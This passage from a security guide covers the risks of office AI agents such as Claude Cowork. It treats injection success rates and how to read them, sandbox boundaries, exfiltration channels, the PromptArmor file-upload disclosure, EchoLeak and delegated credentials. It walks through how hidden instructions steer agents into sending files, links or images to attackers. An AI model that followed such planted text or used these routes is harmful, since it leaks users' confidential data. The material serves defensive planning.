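The same is true of a vendor that builds on another company's model. In June, the models behind Microsoft's Copilot Cowork included Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. VentureBeat gives their attack success rates in the browser, without safeguards, as 31.5% and 50.7%. Copilot Cowork has different tools and Microsoft's own protections, so these rates don't apply to it directly, but they show how much those protections may have to stop. Anthropic's results with auto mode don't replace a test of Microsoft's product.

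Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test. But it refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models compared, and Anthropic cautions that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Better resistance to hidden text therefore does not guarantee better resistance to malicious requests typed by a deceived user.

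### Why the 2025 and 2026 figures do not form a series

In August 2025, Anthropic tested its first browser agent on 123 attack cases, and attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations (Willison, 2025). In November, Anthropic reported a 1.4% success rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. In August 2026, it reported 3.8% for Opus 5 without safeguards and between 0% and 0.3% for recent models with them. The tests differ too much for these figures to establish a trend.

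The November test used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says the company retired its original test after no attack succeeded against its newer models. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who break systems on the owner's behalf. Anthropic also changed the software that checks whether an attack succeeded and added a manual review to remove false alarms. Both sets of figures exclude attacks that never reached the model, for example because the agent did not open the page with the planted text.

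Opus 4.5 was run on both tests, so its results show how much the change of test matters. The safeguards of November 2025 cut its rate from 8.0% to 1.4% on the old test but only from 17.6% to 16.7% on the new one, so they look much weaker under the stronger attacks.

Comparisons within the new test are sounder. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 17.6% of cases against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5, which is a real improvement. When the test changed, Harmonic Security sensibly withdrew the rate of about 1% it had quoted in earlier versions of its guide, instead of presenting the new rates as progress from it.

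### What zero successes can rule out

An agent that blocks every attack in a test may still fail against some later ones. If an attack has a success rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so zero successes in *n* attempts make a true rate above 3/*n* unlikely, at 95% confidence, but do not rule out a lower one.

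The browser test of Opus 5 with auto mode had 129 scenarios with 10 attempts each, or 1,290 attempts. By this rule, the result excludes rates above about 0.23% if every attempt is independent, or above about 2.3% if each scenario counts only once (*n* = 129). Attempts in the same scenario are not fully independent, so the true limit lies between the two.

Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode in which no attack succeeded in 720 runs. An outside researcher's targeted attack later succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small sample. The 3/*n* rule correctly gives a limit of about 0.4% for the commissioned test, but that limit does not cover an attack the testers had not tried.

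### From a rate to a number of incidents

To plan with an attack success rate, a firm also needs to estimate how often its agents encounter attacks. In a hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees, each with one agent that reads 20 documents a day, the agents would read 5 million documents over a year of 250 working days. If one document in 100,000 contains an injection, they would encounter 50 attacks a year. With a success rate of *p*, the expected number of successful attacks is 50 × *p*, and if attacks succeed independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

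| Success rate | Source of the rate | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Opus 4.7, Gray Swan's older benchmark, one attempt | 0.05 | About 5% |
| 3.8% | Opus 5, browser test, no added safeguards | 1.9 | About 86% |
| 17.6% | Opus 4.5, browser test, no added safeguards | 8.8 | Over 99.9% |

At the two limits for a perfect score, 0.23% and 2.3%, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 11% and 69%, respectively. A firm could therefore buy a product that scored 0% and still have a substantial chance of an incident within a year, even if it faced only attacks like those in the test.

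The calculation treats every poisoned document as one attempt and assumes that real attacks are as strong as those in the tests and that the agent has the access an attacker needs. The rate of one in 100,000 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With a tenth as many poisoned documents, the chance of at least one success at the 3.8% rate falls from 86% to about 18%.

The least realistic assumption is that attempts are independent, and published results can test it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some situations are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts often keep failing against the harder ones. The browser test of Opus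 5 shows the same pattern, with all of its roughly 48 successes in 11 of the 129 scenarios. In those 11, attacks worked more than 40% of the time.

This clustering lowers the chance of at least one success but does not change the expected number. If all 50 poisoned documents are copies of one email, and either all work or all fail, then at a rate of 3.8% the firm has a 96.2% chance of no incidents in a year and a 3.8% chance of 50. The average is still 1.9 a year, but a bad year is far worse than it would be if each document worked or failed independently. Anthropic points out that a single planted text can compromise any agent that reads it, so this extreme case describes a mass mailing better than the table does.

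The bookkeeper receives forty invoices a month, or 480 a year, so at the same rates her yearly chance of a successful attack is much smaller, about one in 5,500. But a dishonest supplier does not act at random, so a small firm's risk depends more on the motives of the people who send it documents than on an average across the internet. If one supplier hides an instruction in every monthly invoice, her agent reads 12 attacks a year, and at a 3.8% success rate the chance that at least one works is about 37%.

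### Accepting the risk or planning for a successful attack

The case for accepting the risk has become stronger. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on the perfect score on the 129 scenarios. The tests also give attackers advantages they rarely have in practice. Anthropic notes that its attackers work directly against the test scenarios and can try many times, while a real attacker does not know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with each attempt. The few attacks that got past the full safeguards on Fable 5 all involved low-severity scenarios. Offices already accept some risk of this kind, since employees fall for phishing.

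Pluto Security, by contrast, says firms should assume that injections will occasionally succeed and should limit what a successful one can do. Anthropic's own statements support this. Its help page says the chance of an attack is still not zero, and in November 2025 Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate "represents meaningful risk". According to The Decoder, OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. A successful attack can look like normal activity in the logs, so a firm that has noticed no incidents may still have had some.

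Accounting for the damage a successful injection could do resolves much of the disagreement. An agent that reads public reports and writes summaries into one folder might suffer nine successful injections a year without serious loss. For an agent that can pay suppliers, a 5% chance of one success a year may be too high. A firm cannot tell from the published rates which case it is in, because that depends on its agent's access.

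For any agent that reads strangers' text and can take consequential actions, it is better to plan on the assumption that an injection will succeed. The tests measure known kinds of attack, and attackers can choose their moment, but limits on access keep working when a new technique appears. Attack success rates are still useful for choosing a model, deciding whether to keep auto mode on, and ruling out the riskiest settings, such as screen control with an older model, but they do not justify broad access.

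For the bookkeeper, this could mean having the agent read the invoices and draft the email to the finance manager, but sending it herself. An injection could then no longer email her files to a supplier from her account. It could still put a wrong total in the spreadsheet, so she would also need to check the totals against figures the agent did not produce.

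## What the sandbox encloses and what runs outside it

A sandbox can limit the damage from a successful injection, but only for the parts of the agent that run inside it. Code usually runs inside, while the user's own browser, local MCP servers and screen control do not. Anthropic has moved Cowork's sandbox boundary at least twice since January, so two accurate descriptions of the product can disagree if they were written at different times.

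### Three kinds of isolation

Anthropic isolates each of its three agent products differently. In claude.ai, the agent's code runs in a container, an enclosed group of processes on a shared server. Anthropic adds gVisor, a Google program that handles the container's system requests so they do not go straight to the server's kernel, the core of its operating system. The container lasts for one session and cannot access the files on the user's computer. A compromised agent can do little damage there, but no agent in the container can do local work such as sorting the bookkeeper's invoice folder.

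Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to these requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox built from the operating system's security features. Code in this sandbox may read files and write in the project folder, but it has no network access by default. The change cut permission prompts by 84%, though this figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Because sandboxed code can read files, keeping secrets on the machine depends largely on the network block.

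User approval also offers no protection against what the software does before asking for it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed files from a newly opened project before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The company fixed them by making Claude Code wait to process those files until the user accepts.

Cowork's original VM had its own kernel, which made it a stronger boundary. Anthropic chose it because office workers, unlike programmers, often cannot judge a command before approving it. The engineers give the example of a one-line command that deletes every temporary file in a folder and its subfolders. A bookkeeper would not understand the command, so her approval would not show that it was safe.

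The engineers conclude that isolation should be stronger where users cannot judge the commands they are asked to approve, and that an administrator should set a limit that always applies. They also consider too many restrictions a failure, because they get in the way of experts.

This principle covers commands and leaves room for other kinds of approval. The bookkeeper can judge better than any programmer whether a message to her finance manager should go out, and a VM cannot make that decision. Technical expertise is not a lasting safeguard, because the engineers say that an agent going off track becomes harder to notice as its commands grow more ambitious. A firm should therefore be cautious about exempting its technical staff from isolation.

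### Cowork's original VM

A hypervisor is software that runs a VM and keeps it separate from the host, the real computer. Cowork used the hypervisors that come with Apple's and Microsoft's operating systems. By design, the system inside the VM (the guest) could access only the folders the user had connected and a folder of Claude's settings.

The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store. The VM received a token that gave it limited rights for one session. Cancelling the token did not affect the user's own login. This protects only the credentials in the keychain. If the bookkeeper keeps her supplier passwords in a spreadsheet in the connected folder, the agent can read them.

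In Cowork's original design, the agent loop also ran inside the guest, under an ordinary user account, and no component could exempt a command from the sandbox's limits. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the limits, so an injection or a careless click can get a command to run without them.

Pluto Security analysed this version and found few defences inside the guest. The guest's main service ran with full administrator rights and optional hardening switched off, and the guest's firewall had no rules. Pluto concluded that the VM is the security boundary.

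In Anthropic's account, two of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms work outside the guest's kernel, so the engineers expect them to hold even if the agent takes full control of the guest. The other four depend on the guest, and the engineers deliberately kept them minimal. For example, giving each session its own user account would not stop an agent that had become the guest's administrator.

A flaw in the outer layer is serious because so much depends on it. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed such a flaw, SharedRoot, in July 2026. In a local Mac session, it let an agent with full control of the guest reach files outside the connected folders. Anthropic closed the researchers' report as informative without issuing a fix. Cloud sessions avoid this flaw, but a firm that keeps local sessions on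 Macs should plan for a serious attack to reach everything the user's account can open.

### Why the agent loop and local MCP servers moved out

When Cowork ran entirely in the VM, a user whose VM failed to start had no agent, not even one that could help with the error. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution in the VM. When the VM is unavailable, Claude can still reply and use its file and web tools, but it can't run code until the VM recovers.

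The engineers say the move to the host had minimal security impact because the VM still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That is a fair description of the code, but the file tools now run on the host too, as Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains, and permission checks in the application restrict them to the connected folders. Containing these tools therefore depends on the application checking every request correctly, rather than on a hypervisor separating one whole system from another.

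Such a check can fail on symbolic links, which are folder entries that lead to a file or folder somewhere else. If the software checks only where the link sits, a link in a connected folder can open something outside that folder. The software has to follow the link and then check where it leads. Anthropic's engineers also report that standard parts such as hypervisors held up across their products while the company's own additions failed. Judging by that experience, the move's greater reliance on application code is a real drawback.

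Local MCP servers used to run inside the VM, but some needed to work with programs on the host. Servers were also harder to audit in the VM, and updates to it could break them. They now run on the host, where the VM does not contain them, so the administrator's choice of which servers to allow has replaced a technical limit.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, a June 2026 page for administrators, organisations that had started during the research preview were still on the older design and waiting to be migrated.

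### Local and cloud sessions

Cloud sessions, the default since July 2026 according to Harmonic Security, run both the agent loop and code off the user's computer. Each session gets its own sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic destroys it when the session ends. The sandbox cannot reach private addresses on a company's network, so an attacker who controls it cannot use it to connect directly to the company's internal servers. Connector credentials never enter the sandbox, and the tokens it holds expire within hours.

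In a remote session, more of the work happens on machines the firm does not control, including work on any local file the agent opens. A local session still sends the text the model reads to Anthropic. A program in the local VM can add up a column of salaries and return only the total, but if the model reads the payroll file, the file's contents leave the computer in either kind of session.

A cloud session can reach the bookkeeper's folder only by sending a request through the Claude desktop application on her computer, which checks it against the permissions she has set. The session then fetches a copy of just the file it needs, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. A faulty program in the cloud sandbox should therefore damage only the copy, unless the agent writes the result back. In a local session, the code works on the connected folder itself.

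This link works only while the desktop application is open, and only for scheduled tasks and sessions that began on the desktop. If the bookkeeper's laptop is closed on the first of the month, her invoice task still starts but cannot reach the invoices.

Most of the agent's other tools still act on the user's computer:

| Part of the agent | Local session | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | User's computer, outside the VM | Sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
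| Code the agent writes | VM on the user's computer | Sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| File tools for connected folders | User's computer, with application checks | User's computer, through the desktop application |
| Local MCP servers | User's computer, no sandbox | User's computer, through the desktop application, no sandbox |
| Built-in browser and the user's Chrome | User's computer, outside the VM | User's computer, outside the cloud sandbox |
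| Screen control | User's computer, no sandbox | User's computer, no sandbox |

A cloud sandbox therefore does not protect the laptop from a harmful local MCP server, because the server still runs on the laptop.

The kind of session a customer gets depends on their plan. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* sets out the defaults for organisations, and the company changed the rules for individual plans on 6 October 2026.

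| Plan | Default for new tasks | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Ultra | Cloud only | Nobody, though users can finish older local tasks |
| Team | Cloud sessions on | An owner can turn them off |
| Enterprise | Cloud sessions off | An owner can turn them on, then grant them to chosen groups |

A session stays where it started, either in the cloud or on the computer, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. The new version that combines chat with Cowork has no local option. On the Team and Enterprise plans, a separate setting controls that version, so an administrator who wants to keep local sessions should leave the setting off.

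### Device policy and cloud sessions

Companies often control their laptops with mobile device management (MDM) software, which installs settings on every managed machine. According to Anthropic's architecture page, the MDM settings for Cowork configure the desktop application, so they still apply when a cloud session goes through that application to reach a file or a local MCP server. Harmonic Security's claim that allowing cloud sessions "removes device policy entirely" is therefore broader than that page supports.

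The same settings have no effect on code that runs on Anthropic's servers. If an employee starts a session in a web browser on her home computer, the session may never involve a machine the company manages.

Administrators can partly close this gap with organisation-wide settings, which Anthropic enforces on its side. These settings control whether cloud sessions are available and which network addresses the sandbox may contact, and they can require members to use an enrolled device and to have signed in recently. On managed laptops, administrators can also use MDM to switch off local MCP servers, which leaves a cloud session with only the file tools for connected folders.

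A firm that wrote its policy for local sessions should therefore separate the MDM settings that limit the desktop application from those that limit the VM. The application settings still matter for cloud sessions, but any rule about the VM needs an equivalent in the organisation-wide settings.

### How much a connected folder exposes

A sandbox doesn't prevent damage inside a folder that the agent is allowed to change. Anthropic's engineers describe three modes for connecting a folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The bookkeeper could connect the invoices as read-only and give the agent a separate folder for the spreadsheet. An injection or a mistake could then damage the spreadsheet but not the invoices, and she could rerun the job.

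Harmonic reports that since 4 September 2026, users have been able to connect their whole home folder, an entire drive, or the folders where Windows and macOS applications keep their data, which makes it easier to connect too much. Some files remain off-limits, including the keys for remote logins and the credentials for Amazon's and Google's cloud services. These exceptions help programmers more than bookkeepers, whose payroll files and contracts have no such protection. Administrators can use the managed setting `allowedWorkspaceFolders` to limit which folders users can connect, and Harmonic considers a written policy alone no longer enough.

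The agent can also ask for more access during a task. In one session that Pluto Security observed, it requested access to a folder five times, and each request needed the user's approval. A user who approves every request may end up giving the agent far more access than the task needs.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork cannot reach local files, so an attack on the agent has no connected folder on the laptop to damage. The agent runs inside the customer's Microsoft 365 tenant, the part of Microsoft's cloud that holds one organisation's accounts and data, according to the news article *Anthropic takes Claude Cowork out of preview and straight into the enterprise*.

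The agent shares the user's access to mail and documents in Microsoft 365. At a firm that keeps nearly everything there, it may be able to do more damage than a Claude Cowork session with one connected folder and no connectors. A firm can learn little about the risk from the sandbox's location unless it also compares what each agent can reach from it.

Comparing the sandboxes themselves is harder. Willison often complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praised Anthropic's account as an exception. A firm choosing between products could ask each vendor which protections would remain if an attacker controlled everything inside the sandbox.

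### Screen control

According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Cowork controls the screen when it has no connector for a program and cannot do the job in a browser. Suppose a bookkeeper's accounting package runs only on her desktop. Once she approves the application, the agent clicks and types in it as she would, with no sandbox between the agent and the application.

Anthropic warns that Claude can use an approved application to open, change or delete files outside the connected folders. Cowork normally asks for permission before permanently deleting files, but this safeguard does not cover deletions made through screen control. A bookkeeper's choice of folders therefore no longer limits the agent once it can use her accounting package to open and save files elsewhere.

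The remaining limits apply to whole applications. Claude asks the user before using each one, Anthropic blocks some investment and cryptocurrency applications by default, and the user can block others. These limits are incomplete because one application can open another. If Claude clicks a link in an approved mail program, the link may open in a browser the user has not approved. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the browser window but cannot stop the link from opening.

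On macOS 15 or later, the agent works in background windows by default. This lets the user do other work, but makes them less likely to notice if the agent clicks the wrong thing.

Anthropic's instructions for administrators now describe a gradual beta release of screen control on Team and Enterprise plans. On those plans, it works only in the combined version of chat and Cowork, and only after an owner turns it on. Harmonic's September guide lists the feature as available only on the individual Pro and Max plans, and one passage on Anthropic's page about it still excludes Team and Enterprise. An administrator who left screen control out of the firm's threat model because of the earlier guidance should add it before enabling the combined version.

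For the invoice job, the bookkeeper could export the month's records from the accounting package herself and put the file in the read-only folder, instead of letting the agent control the screen. The agent would then have the figures it needs without being able to change the accounts.

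## How data leaves: network rules and permitted channels

Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. A sandbox makes it harder by limiting which network addresses the agent's code can contact. But data can still leave through a permitted address or a tool that the rules do not cover.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

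- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

Willison's last item covers sending mail and any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image or gives the user a link to click.

The bookkeeper's agent has all three, since it can open her files, read suppliers' invoices and send mail. A single tool can also combine them. Willison's example is an MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The server could read reports that anyone can file, open private projects and publish changes that exposed the private material.

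He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. He lists more than a dozen earlier cases in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

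An attacker needs something to steal, influence over the agent and a way to receive the data, so removing any one of these stops this kind of theft. But it is hard to be sure that one is really gone. A firm could block every outside source and still have an employee paste in an attacker's prompt, as happened in Anthropic's February exercise. The three can also come together across separate sessions. If the agent saves notes from the payroll file on Monday and browses the web with the same folder connected on Tuesday, the second session has all three.

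The trifecta describes theft, so it leaves out accidental leaks. An agent that attaches the wrong customer's statement to an email leaks private data without reading any hostile text.

An agent can still do damage inside the firm when no data can leave. PromptArmor warns of destructive changes to local files when nobody has to approve actions. A prompt injection could also change a supplier's bank details in a payment list, and the bookkeeper would then send money to the wrong account. For this reason, a related scheme called the Rule of Two counts the ability to change things as well as the ability to communicate.

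### The January 2026 disclosure

Cowork's first version ran in a VM that blocked nearly all network addresses. Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an attacker could still get files out through one of the addresses the VM allowed.

In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property files and gave Cowork a document containing hidden instructions. Cowork then uploaded a loan estimate from the folder to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled, and it never asked the user for approval. The estimate contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

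The upload went to Anthropic's API, the address through which software uses the company's services. Cowork needs this address to work, so the network rules had to permit it. The API also lets customers store files in their accounts. Because the request carried the attacker's access key, the file went to the attacker's account.

Most of the boundaries worked as designed. The agent read only files in the connected folder, and its code stayed inside the VM. The network check found the destination on its list, but nothing checked whose account would receive the file.

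PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but in a separate test the stronger Opus 4.5 sent customer records out by the same route.

According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in claude.ai, and Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on 16 January that Anthropic was preparing an update to Cowork's VM. Anthropic's engineers later listed the case among risks they had missed. That description is hard to reconcile with Rehberger's report, unless they mean they missed how much more serious the flaw would become once the agent could read a user's own folders.

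Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy, a program inside the VM that checks outgoing requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that VM for the session, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address.

The engineers put the check in the VM because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, and only the VM can identify which token belongs to its session. However, an agent that took full control of the VM might be able to interfere with the proxy. The fix therefore probably protects better against an ordinary injection than against an attack that also exploits a flaw in the VM.

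### Allowlists as grants of capability

An allowlist is a list of permitted network addresses. Anthropic's engineers used to think of it as a filter on destinations, but after the disclosure they suggested treating it as a "capability grant", because permitting an address permits everything the agent can do there. In this case, permission to use the model included permission to upload files to any customer's account.

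The same problem arises at any address that many organisations share. Anthropic's *Web tools*, a documentation page for the version of Claude Desktop that runs models through a provider the customer chooses, gives a cloud provider's API as an example. If the allowlist includes that API, commands in the sandbox can call it with any account's credentials and send data to an account outside the firm.

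GitHub is another address that administrators commonly allow. Pluto Security found it on the short list of allowed addresses for Team and Enterprise plans, along with sites that distribute software packages. The agent's code may need to download public software from GitHub, but GitHub also accepts uploads and comments from anyone with an account. An injected agent might publish the bookkeeper's files in a stranger's project, and a check on the destination would allow the request. This is an inference from Anthropic's reasoning, not a reported attack on Cowork.

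Anthropic's fix would be hard to apply to GitHub. It works because Anthropic issues the tokens for its own API and can recognise the right one. For GitHub, a firm would instead need a proxy that can inspect encrypted traffic and distinguish downloads from uploads, or its own store of approved packages. Removing GitHub from the list is simpler, and few bookkeepers need it.

Enterprise customers can use a setup called tenant restrictions, in which the firm's network proxy adds the organisation's identifier to traffic bound for Anthropic, and Anthropic then refuses accounts from other organisations. Harmonic Security reports that this covers access keys as well as ordinary logins. It could therefore provide a second defence against an attacker's key, but only for traffic that passes through the firm's proxy, which excludes traffic from a cloud sandbox.

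Default network access differs by plan. Harmonic reports that new Enterprise organisations have no network access by default, while Team plans allow package sites. Anthropic's article is inconsistent about the Team setting. Individual subscribers have network access and no administrator controls over it.

The allowlist does not always show every permitted address. According to the documentation for the provider-hosted version, a command-line tool from a plugin can also contact any address the plugin declares, regardless of the administrator's list. In Anthropic's standard service, a change to the list applies only to new sessions, so an administrator who removes an address during an incident also has to end running sessions.

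### Channels outside the network rules

Anthropic's documentation distinguishes three parts of Claude Desktop that make network connections: the application, the agent and the sandboxed shell where the agent's commands run. A limit on the shell does not automatically apply to the other two. Anthropic says the network rules on Team and Enterprise plans do not cover web search, web fetch (the tool that retrieves a page) or MCP connections, including Claude in Chrome. The guides also describe how data can leave through the screen, chat applications and shared documents.

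| Channel | How data could leave | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | In the words of a query | Turn search off where the job does not need it |
| Web fetch | In the address of the requested page | Refuse addresses that the agent composed itself |
| Connectors and remote MCP servers | In a message, file or record | Block the tools that write or send |
| Local MCP servers | Through the computer's own connection | Turn them off, or allow only reviewed servers |
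| Browser | In a form, message or upload | Permit a few sites, or turn the browser off |
| Screen control | By typing into another application | Leave it off |
| Link previews | In an address that a chat application loads | Turn off previews for the agent's messages |
| Shared documents | In a file or page that others can open | Restrict sharing and keep output in a private folder |

A web search query goes to the search provider, where an attacker would not normally see it, but a web fetch request goes to the page's owner, who may be the attacker. Anthropic limits web fetch to search results and addresses the user has shared, which should stop the agent from composing an address that contains private data. Willison admired this design but reported in 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it.

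Pluto advises administrators to disable web search unless an approved task needs it, though the guides disagree about whether administrators can disable it for Cowork. Anthropic's own pages conflict on whether the organisation's network settings apply to web fetch. Its architecture overview says they do in local sessions. An administrator could test this by asking the agent to fetch a harmless page from an address the settings do not allow.

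Data can still leave through connectors even when their credentials are kept out of the cloud sandbox. Anthropic's servers make the connector calls, so an email the agent sends this way bypasses the sandbox's network proxy. The firm has to restrict the connector itself, and Anthropic lets administrators block individual tools. Harmonic gives the example of a Slack connection that can read a channel but not post to it. The bookkeeper's firm could similarly let her agent search mail but not send it.

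Permitting a website also permits whatever the agent can do through it. Harmonic suggests allowing five to ten trusted sites for firms that keep the browser on. If one of them is a webmail service, the agent can write to anyone. The supplier portal is even harder to handle, because the bookkeeper's agent must visit it to collect invoices and the dishonest supplier may own it. Anything the agent types there would then go straight to that supplier. Administrators should also test the setting, since PromptArmor found that Cowork's blocklist did not appear to block the sites on it.

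Link previews can leak data without anyone clicking. Slack and similar applications load the addresses in a message to show a title and picture. Willison (2024) explained in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that if a prompt-injected agent posts a link with private data in the address, the preview request sends that data to the site's owner. PromptArmor later found that the agent OpenClaw was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. Software that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its messages, so the fix may lie with the chat application or the software that posts there, rather than in the agent's own settings.

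Documents can carry data out after the agent has finished. If the bookkeeper's output folder syncs to a drive she shares with suppliers, saving a file there sends it to them. Claude can also build artifacts, which are interactive pages that users can share. Harmonic points out that a shared artifact uses the viewer's access, so a page made by a junior employee could query a director's mailbox once the director opens it and approves the connection. Anthropic turns off public links to artifacts by default on Team and Enterprise plans, and on every plan it blocks public sharing of artifacts that use connectors.

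### Defences for links and images

Opening a web address can disclose information because the website receives the whole address, including anything someone has added to the end. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log these requests. Images create the same risk, since an application may open their addresses automatically to load them. In December 2023, OpenAI began checking images before ChatGPT displayed them, according to Willison's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023).

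OpenAI now uses a broader defence called Safe Url. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says it checks whether information from the conversation is about to reach a third party. If so, OpenAI either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. Safe Url covers pages opened in the Atlas browser, and searches made and pages opened by Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent.

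According to *AI agent link safety*, a summary by the consultancy Gend, OpenAI looks up each address in a web index built separately from users' conversations. If the exact address was already public, it is unlikely to contain the bookkeeper's data, and the agent may load it automatically. Otherwise, the user may see a warning. This check does not require OpenAI to recognise the attack, but a user who sees the warning can still open the link.

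*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, notes that small amounts of data could still leak and suggests limiting repeated visits to the same address. It also raises the concern that some OpenAI developers might not know about the defence and could release a feature without it.

Microsoft relies more on fixed rules and data controls. Microsoft (2025) describes blocking known exfiltration methods outright, along with data governance and requests for user consent. The blocked methods include images inserted through HTML and malicious links, according to Cyber Security News, and the governance includes sensitivity labels on documents. A fixed rule always stops the exact method it covers, but it does nothing against a method nobody has thought of. Labels can help against unknown methods because the agent cannot leak a document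 it is not allowed to read.

An earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot illustrates the weakness of blocking only known methods. Researchers at Aim Labs discovered it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, and *EchoLeak* (2025) reconstructs the case. An attacker only had to send an email, without the victim clicking anything. Hidden instructions in the email got past Microsoft's injection classifier, and a link in an unexpected format got past the filter meant to remove it. The application then loaded an image automatically. Its list of permitted addresses should have stopped the data from leaving, but it included a Microsoft Teams address that could relay the request to the attacker.

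In both EchoLeak and the Cowork disclosure a year later, the vendor trusted its own address and overlooked what outsiders could do through it. Anthropic's fix covers both variants because the proxy checks the token and blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch from elsewhere. For each address on its own list, a firm can ask whether outsiders can hold accounts there and whether the service will forward data on request. If either answer is yes, checking the destination is not enough.

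## Accounts, connectors and logged-in browsers

An agent needs accounts as well as network access. The bookkeeper has to sign in to her mail service and approve the connection before the agent can email the finance manager. This gives the agent delegated authority, the right to act on her behalf. Anyone who can influence the agent may then be able to use that authority too.

### The confused deputy

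The procurement agent in the six agencies' scenario was a confused deputy, since an attacker without its rights got it to use them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had the right to write in a protected system directory. Users could choose which file received the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file in that directory. The user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the software-security firm Semgrep, predicts that web agents will create a great many such deputies.

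In Hardy's story, the operating system correctly checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file, but it had no way to check whose purpose the compiler was serving. A mail service has the same limitation when an agent sends a message. It can confirm that the login is valid and that the account may send mail, but it can't tell whether the bookkeeper asked for the message or a supplier's hidden sentence prompted it. A second login factor doesn't help, because it confirms who signed in, perhaps weeks before the agent acted.

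Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to one resource that also carries the right to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would have used that right instead of its own to write the file. This is harder to arrange for an office agent because the bookkeeper gives it a goal and lets it choose the files and recipients. She can still limit the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read mail but not send it.

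### Three ways to give an agent access

The simplest arrangement gives the agent all of the user's rights. Microsoft explains in its training page *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations* that Copilot Cowork "acts as you". Most office workers can open far more than any one task requires, and PromptArmor warns that the agent can open everything shared with its user. It could therefore open a payroll folder that someone shared with the whole company by mistake. Microsoft does withhold a few rights, so the agent can't delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint or read encrypted ones.

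A narrower token gives the agent only some of the user's rights. Claude Cowork's session token works this way for the sandbox, but the connectors have separate credentials. Restricting what the mail connector can do therefore requires a narrower mail permission, not just a narrower session token. Microsoft gives the example of `Mail.Read`, which lets an agent read one user's mailbox after the user or an administrator consents. When an agent works on a user's behalf, Microsoft can issue a token that carries both the agent's identity and the user's delegated permissions, so a service can distinguish the agent from the user.

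The third arrangement is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, uses service accounts in shared channels. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues that having an agent act as the user fails when it keeps working after the user logs off, or when several people direct it. An administrator instead decides what Claude can access in each channel. Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and a single identity across a workspace's public channels.

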